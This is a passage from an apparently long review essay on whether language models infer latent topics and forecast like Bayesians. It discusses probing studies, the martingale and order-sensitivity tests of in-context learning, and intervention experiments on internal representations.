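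The team then probed the plain LSTM. From its hidden state at a given point in a document, the probe predicted the topic mixture that TDLM, one of the topic-guided systems, inferred from the text up to that point. This is closer to the theory than using an average over a finished document. On the news articles, the probe explained 62% of the variance in the topic mixtures, compared with 13% for an untrained LSTM, and identified the largest topic 34% of the time, compared with 4%. Across the four collections, it identified the largest topic between 18% and 51% of the time. The results were weaker with TopicRNN's topics as the target, which are largely incoherent. In that test, training raised accuracy on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, only from 19.7% to 20.8%.

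The untrained LSTM's 4% is also far below the untrained GPT-2's scores, even those with 100 topics. The targets differ, but averaging is a likely reason for the gap. A random LSTM's hidden state soon loses information about earlier words, while an average over positions retains some information about every word.

Zheng and colleagues explain the missing gain by saying that the LSTM already has some topic information and that the exact topic vector is "unnecessary for the task". The first explanation fits the argument from de Finetti, which predicts that supplying the topics should make no difference to a network that has already inferred them. But if a network can predict equally well without the exact mixture, then an LDA mixture only roughly approximates what a forecaster of real text has to infer. A probe that explains 62% of the variance is compatible with both explanations.

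### Topics inferred from the models' own predictions

*Deep de Finetti* concedes that LDA's topics are unlikely to match the analysis that language models make, and suggests looking for a method that doesn't depend on a separate LDA model. The newsgroup posts have human labels, which are the groups people sent them to. If each post is assigned to its largest topic, purity is the share of posts that belong to the most common newsgroup in their topic. LDA's purity was only 0.30 in a comparison by Li, Abaskohi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Topic Modeling by Distilling Soft Labels from Language Models*. A language model could therefore be right about the subject of a post and still disagree with LDA.

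Topics can also be learned from the language model's next-word predictions, without LDA. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Bayesian Inference to Uncover the Latent Themes of Large Language Models*, trained a small network on top of Llama 3.2-1B to do this. At each word of a text, an encoder converts the model's hidden state into a topic mixture, and a decoder uses that mixture to reconstruct the model's next-word probabilities over a vocabulary of 2,000 frequent words. When the network learned 50 topics from short news items, GPT-4o rated the relatedness of the words in each topic at 2.74 out of 3 on average, compared with 1.86 for LDA.

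In a collection of encyclopedia entries, the film topic begins "crime, drama, thriller, romance, comedy", and the company topic begins "retailer, brand, company, distributor". The words in each topic could replace one another in a sentence, whereas the words in an LDA topic tend to occur in the same document. This is expected, because next-word predictions depend on the grammar of the sentence as well as the subject matter. In the terms of Griffiths and colleagues' composite model, such a topic combines a word class with a theme. The choice of layer again mattered little, with a rating of 2.64 for hidden states from layer 2 and 2.74 for those from the last layer.

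The method cannot show that Llama uses these topics in its computation. The added network sets the number of topics and the form of the mixture, so it would describe any set of forecasts as a mixture of that many topics.

In 2026, Li and colleagues gave a small language model a document, asked for a single-word label for its theme, and recorded the probabilities of 2,000 possible answers. They then trained topic models to reproduce those probabilities. On the newsgroup posts, with a standard neural topic model, purity rose from 0.36 to between 0.52 and 0.56, depending on which of five language models supplied the probabilities. Size again made little difference, with purity of 0.52 for a model with 0.3 billion parameters and 0.56 for one with 8 billion. When they replaced the language model's hidden states with vectors from a general-purpose text encoder, purity on the posts fell by less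 than 0.02, so the information isn't specific to models trained on next-word prediction.

*Do LLM Embedding Spaces Recover Expert Structure?* (2026) reports a somewhat larger effect of model size in a related test on Reddit posts. It measures how well topics match the forums the posts came from, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. LDA scored 0.42, and topics based on the embeddings of models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters scored 0.45 and 0.49. Fine-tuning the models helped much more than increasing their size, raising their scores to 0.58 and 0.63.

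The prompting result shows that these models can use a post's theme when asked for it. When a model names the theme, the information has reached the output through the model's own layers, without a probe. The result does not show whether models also use the theme when predicting the next word of an ordinary post.

### Altering the representation

A direct test would change the topic information inside a model and measure the effect on its predictions. For example, one could push the embeddings along the direction that a probe associates with weather while the model processes a neutral text, then check whether "storm" and "winds" become more probable. *Deep de Finetti* reports no such intervention.

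*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that researchers have used directions found by linear probes to steer models as well as to measure them. According to *AdaptiveK* (2025), Tigges and colleagues found in 2023 that a single direction controls whether a model's output is positive or negative in sentiment, and Turner and colleagues identified a direction for topic the same year. Like topic, sentiment depends little on word order, so the sentiment result makes it plausible that topic directions affect output too. But it isn't evidence about the topic mixtures that the Princeton probes decoded.

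Even a successful push would be limited evidence that GPT-2 relies on an estimate of the topic mixture. In the last layer, nearly any change to the embedding alters some word probabilities, because the output is a linear map of the whole vector. A model may also respond to an artificially strong signal that it hardly uses normally. Removing the signal would be more informative. If GPT-2 relies on the estimate, erasing the directions that carry it should raise perplexity on content words such as "hurricane", leave perplexity on "the" and "of" almost unchanged, and harm predictions more than erasing the same number of random directions.

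## What the findings say about in-context learning and Bayesian inference

*Deep de Finetti* distinguishes its work from three earlier papers that also treated language models as performing implicit Bayesian inference. Those papers analysed the models' behaviour, not their internal vectors, and aimed to explain in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. *Deep de Finetti* includes no experiment on in-context learning, so its results bear on the subject only by inference.

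In *An Explanation of In-Context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie and colleagues (2021) assume that a hidden concept, such as the format of a short biography, governs each training document. The words follow a hidden Markov model that depends on this concept, so predicting them well requires inferring the concept from the text so far. If a prompt lists several people with their nationalities, a language model can infer what the examples have in common and apply it to the next name. Xie and colleagues prove that, under some further assumptions, a perfectly trained model would do this.

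Like the Princeton group, Wang and colleagues (2023) connected language models to topic models in *Large Language Models Are Latent Variable Models*. But Wang's "topic" is the task that the examples in a prompt illustrate, such as labelling reviews as positive or negative. Wang and colleagues used this idea to choose the examples that best identify a task.

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Griffiths and colleagues tried to predict where language models fail. They reasoned that a system trained to predict text will do better when the right answer is probable as text, even if that probability is irrelevant to the task. Decoding a shift cipher is mechanical, because every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Yet GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a high-probability sequence of words, and only 13% when it was a low-probability one. In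 Bayesian terms, a strong prior over text was competing with the evidence in the message. In a 2024 follow-up, they found that OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, did much better overall, but still got more answers right and used fewer reasoning tokens when the answer was probable.

McCoy's method, like the argument from de Finetti, starts from the problem a system was trained to solve and leaves open how the network solves it. In *Bayes in the Age of Intelligent Machines* (2024), Griffiths, Zhu, Grant and McCoy argue that Bayesian models and neural networks belong to different levels of analysis and complement each other. On this view, a Bayesian description of a network's behaviour can be useful even if nothing inside the network resembles Bayes' rule.

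Griffiths has kept to this position. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models by Inferring Prior Distributions*, fit a prior to models' answers but say they do not assume the models use Bayesian inference to produce them. In one test, they asked small Gemma and Llama models which of the 26 alphabet shifts had produced a random string of letters. Such a string gives no reason to prefer any shift, but the fitted priors were uneven and differed from model to model.

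### From documents to prompts

The best reason to extend the argument to in-context learning is that the examples in a prompt often fit de Finetti's theorem better than the words of a document do. If a user lists twenty labelled reviews, their order is usually arbitrary. Replacing each word in the predictive equation with a labelled example, and the topic mixture with the task, gives an ideal forecast for the next label that averages over possible tasks.

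*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) sets out this connection formally. It notes that many accounts of in-context learning treat the examples as independent draws from one distribution, which makes them exchangeable. A model forecasts like a Bayesian who makes that assumption if and only if the model itself treats the examples as exchangeable.

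Even when the examples in a prompt are exchangeable, a language model may not treat them that way. Ordinary text seldom consists of independent examples in arbitrary order. In a diary, a league table or a numbered list, later items differ systematically from earlier ones, and a good predictor of text should expect them to. Falck and colleagues point out that even the ideal reasoner in Xie and colleagues' theory does not assume exchangeable examples. The theory's other assumptions, however, make it behave much as if it did.

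### The martingale property

Falck and colleagues test language models on a consequence of exchangeability called the martingale property. Given the same data, the forecast for the next item must equal the forecast for any later item:

p(xₙ₊₁ = x | x₁, …, xₙ) = p(xₙ₊ₖ = x | x₁, …, xₙ) for every k ≥ 1

Suppose a Bayesian starts out considering every bias of a coin equally likely, then sees two heads in three tosses. The forecast probability of heads on the next toss is (2 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 0.6. The Bayesian then invents a fourth toss by drawing from this forecast and treats it as real. If the invented toss is heads, the forecast rises to 4/6, and if it is tails, the forecast falls to 3/6. The average new forecast is 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6, the same as before.

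If a model gave heads a probability of 0.60, and moved to 0.70 after heads and 0.55 after tails, its updated forecast would average 0.64 (0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.55). Its probability of heads would have risen without any new information about the coin. Falck and colleagues call this an "introspective hallucination".

They conclude that a model that violates the property is not following "any reasonable notion of probabilistic conditioning". This is too strong, because an autoregressive model always assigns a probability to every complete sequence, and its forecasts are the conditional probabilities of that distribution. A drift in the forecasts means that the distribution gives later tosses different odds from earlier ones, as might be right for a coin that wears down. The drift does rule out a Bayesian who is sure that the tosses are independent and the bias is fixed. The prompts in these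 tests state both conditions, so a violation shows that the model has not properly used this information.

The property also matters for measuring uncertainty, which a forecast of the next outcome alone does not reveal. Mittal, Li and colleagues point out in *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) that the forecast probability of heads on the next toss is 0.5 both for a fair coin and for a coin that always lands on the same, unknown side. The forecasts differ only when they cover several tosses together.

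Falck and colleagues therefore had models generate many runs of tosses and measured the spread in the proportion of heads between runs. For a Bayesian model, this spread should roughly halve each time the number of observed tosses quadruples, provided the runs lengthen in the same proportion.

### Coins, numbers and patients

In their first experiment, Falck and colleagues gave each model a series of tosses from a coin with a bias of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and had it continue the series 200 times. A model passed if its results lay within the 95% range for an exact Bayesian. Most models passed when they were given 50 tosses and generated 25 more. The main exception was GPT-4, which failed for two of the three biases. Models failed more often when they generated 100 tosses. In an additional test with 100 observed and 1,000 generated tosses, Llama 2 and Mistral drifted steadily towards one outcome.

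Any imperfect imitation of a Bayesian would fail eventually. If a model has a 1% chance of error at each step, the chance of at least one error is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. Falck and colleagues make this point, so they concentrate on short runs. Their other two experiments are more damaging because most models failed them even on short runs.

The second experiment used numbers from a normal distribution with an unknown mean and a variance of 1, which the prompt stated. When the true mean was −1, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property, although models often passed when the mean was 0. GPT-3.5 instead produced numbers with a variance of 0.71, whereas a Bayesian's must have a variance above 1 because uncertainty about the mean adds to the noise. The third experiment used short records of imaginary patients. Of those with a fever, 70% had a disease, compared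 with 30% of those without. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both departed from the Bayesian range.

With a fair coin, uncertainty also shrank more slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 than Bayesian inference requires, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen few tosses. Mistral and the largest GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate.

The worst performers overall, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, were also the only models tuned to follow instructions, which may have made their forecasts less Bayesian. Fine-tuning a small GPT-3 on 10,000 series of coin tosses made its forecasts more Bayesian, though the model still failed some checks. That fits the argument from de Finetti, which guarantees Bayesian forecasts only from a model that has learned to fit exchangeable data. Falck and colleagues cite *Deep de Finetti* in a discussion of word order, not among the accounts of in-context learning that they dispute, and they do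 not present their results as a reply to it.

### Sensitivity to order

An exchangeable forecaster must also ignore the order of the data it has seen. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, gave models 50 tosses of a coin with a 75% chance of heads, followed by 50 tosses of a coin with a 75% chance of tails. The models' forecasts moved in the right direction, but faster than ordinary Bayesian updating allows. The rule that best described them multiplies the weight of all earlier tosses by a factor γ whenever a new toss arrives. In ordinary updating γ is 1, but the fitted values ranged from 0.31 to 0.91.

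For Llama 3.1-8B, γ was 0.88. Under this rule the weights can never add up to more than 1 / (1 − γ), so the model's forecast depends on the equivalent of about eight tosses, however many the prompt contains. That is a serious departure from Bayesian forecasting if the coin never changes, although Gupta and colleagues call the discount slight and attribute most departures to poor priors. In this experiment the coin did change, and a Bayesian who allowed for that would also discount old tosses.

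A forecaster that follows the discounting rule would pass the martingale test. If a is the discounted number of heads and N the discounted total, the forecast is a/N, and its expected value after one more generated toss is

(γa + a/N) / (γN + 1) = a/N

A model can satisfy the martingale property and still depend on the order of its data. Ignoring that order doesn't guarantee exchangeability either. Mittal and colleagues prove that some transformers designed to ignore order can still violate exchangeability when they generate further items.

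Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, concede that sensitivity to order rules out exact Bayesian inference, and measure how much it worsens a model's forecasts. They use log loss, which penalizes a forecaster for giving the actual outcome a low probability. A model's average excess over the Bayesian loss has two parts: the excess that remains after averaging its forecasts over many orderings, and the additional loss from relying on a single ordering.

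The measured effects are small. After 256 tosses, the total excess was 0.020 bits per toss for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and 0.011 for one with 14 billion. On exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, reordering the examples in the prompt typically changed the probability of the correct answer by 1.6 percentage points.

However, a noticeable error in a forecast may add little to the log loss. Forecasting 0.58 when the correct figure is 0.5 adds only about 0.02 bits, so one ordering could produce a forecast of 0.42 and another 0.58 with that average increase. After 256 tosses, the observed frequency of heads is almost exactly the Bayesian forecast, so the comparison after four tosses is more informative. There, the order-averaged forecasts of the two Qwen models were closer to the Bayesian forecast than to the raw frequency, by 0.13 and 0.15 bits. This supports the "in expectation"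 of the title, but a user who supplies one prompt gets the forecast for one ordering.

Chlon and colleagues also traced the order sensitivity to positional encoding, the signal that gives a transformer each token's place in the text. Small transformers that they trained without this signal, and with a final step that pools all positions, were insensitive to order. When they reset the position numbers for each example in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the variance due to order fell about 21-fold, but the forecasts became slightly worse.

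### Repeated answers to one question

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) object that tasks such as generating random numbers are artificial. They asked Llama-3.1-8B to answer the same multiple-choice question many times in succession, with its earlier answers still visible. The average probabilities of the options drifted for about five answers and then settled. They note that settling is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property. When they started the sequence with five answers that the model had given independently, most of the drift disappeared.

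Kim and colleagues interpret the settled probabilities as the model's underlying belief, but their accuracy figures cast doubt on this. On a test of common-sense questions, the estimate from the repeated answers was correct 50% of the time, compared with 78% when they asked each question directly. Supplying the five independent answers restored accuracy to 78%, so the format may have distorted the model's answers before they settled. The exercise also provides no new evidence about the question, so it tests whether a model is self-consistent, not whether it learns from examples as a Bayesian would.

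### Topic information and incoherent forecasts

A model can hold accurate topic information and still make incoherent forecasts. A successful probe shows only that some estimate inside the model tracks the true topics across a typical collection of documents, whereas a coherence test checks whether forecasts that ought to be equal are equal.

A forecaster that follows the discounting rule can encode a coin's bias well and still make forecasts far from a Bayesian's. Suppose one with γ = 0.88 observes long series of tosses from many coins, with biases spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its forecasts would account for about 89% of the variance in the biases, so a linear probe for the bias would do well. But it would give heads a probability of 0.2% after 50 heads followed by 50 tails, and 99.8% after 50 tails followed by 50 heads. A Bayesian with a uniform prior would give 50% in both cases.

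Training also rewards a model more for tracking topics than for treating coin tosses correctly, because knowing the topic helps predict content words throughout a document, while long lists of independent tosses are rare in ordinary text. The failures on coins therefore don't show that a model's topic estimates are incoherent. Nor does decoding topics from a model show that it learns from examples like a Bayesian. *Deep de Finetti* does not include a martingale test for topics, which would have a model continue a document many times and check whether the average estimated topic mixture stayed the same.

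Chlon and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B uses the number of heads and the number of tosses to forecast coin tosses, although its forecasts still change with the order of the tosses. A linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly from the model's internal vector (R² = 0.9998) and the proportion of heads less precisely (R² = 0.90). The researchers then took the part of the vector that carried this information from one prompt and inserted it into the model while it processed another. This moved the output 85% to 88% of the way to the output for the first prompt, while inserting random components of the same size had almost no effect.

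In other tasks, models only partly use such information. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In one task, a model saw a user's film ratings, inferred which of four types the user belonged to, and predicted the user's rating of another film. Larger models identified the type better but did not reliably predict the rating better. In forecasts of coin tosses, small models often gave probabilities too close to 0.5, while large models often gave probabilities too close to 0 or 1.

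In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) looked for the same gap inside models. The models had to recommend one of three flights to a user whose preferences showed only in earlier choices. The study compared two versions of Gemma-2 9B, one fine-tuned on the recommendations of an exact Bayesian and the other on the user's true choices. The first agreed with the exact Bayesian 84% of the time, and the second did so 69% of the time.

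They then used a linear probe to decode each version's estimate of the user's preferences, and a formula to calculate the best flight from that estimate. Agreement rose by only two points for the Bayesian-trained version but by nine for the other, which evidently held information that it did not fully use. Part of that gain may have come from the formula, which uses the exact details of each flight, while the model has to extract them from text.

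Tsvilodub and colleagues also replaced part of the internal vectors with a typical vector for a different preference. In the middle layers of the Bayesian-trained version, this often changed the recommendation as Bayes' rule requires. In the upper layers it had no such effect, although a probe could still decode the preferences there.
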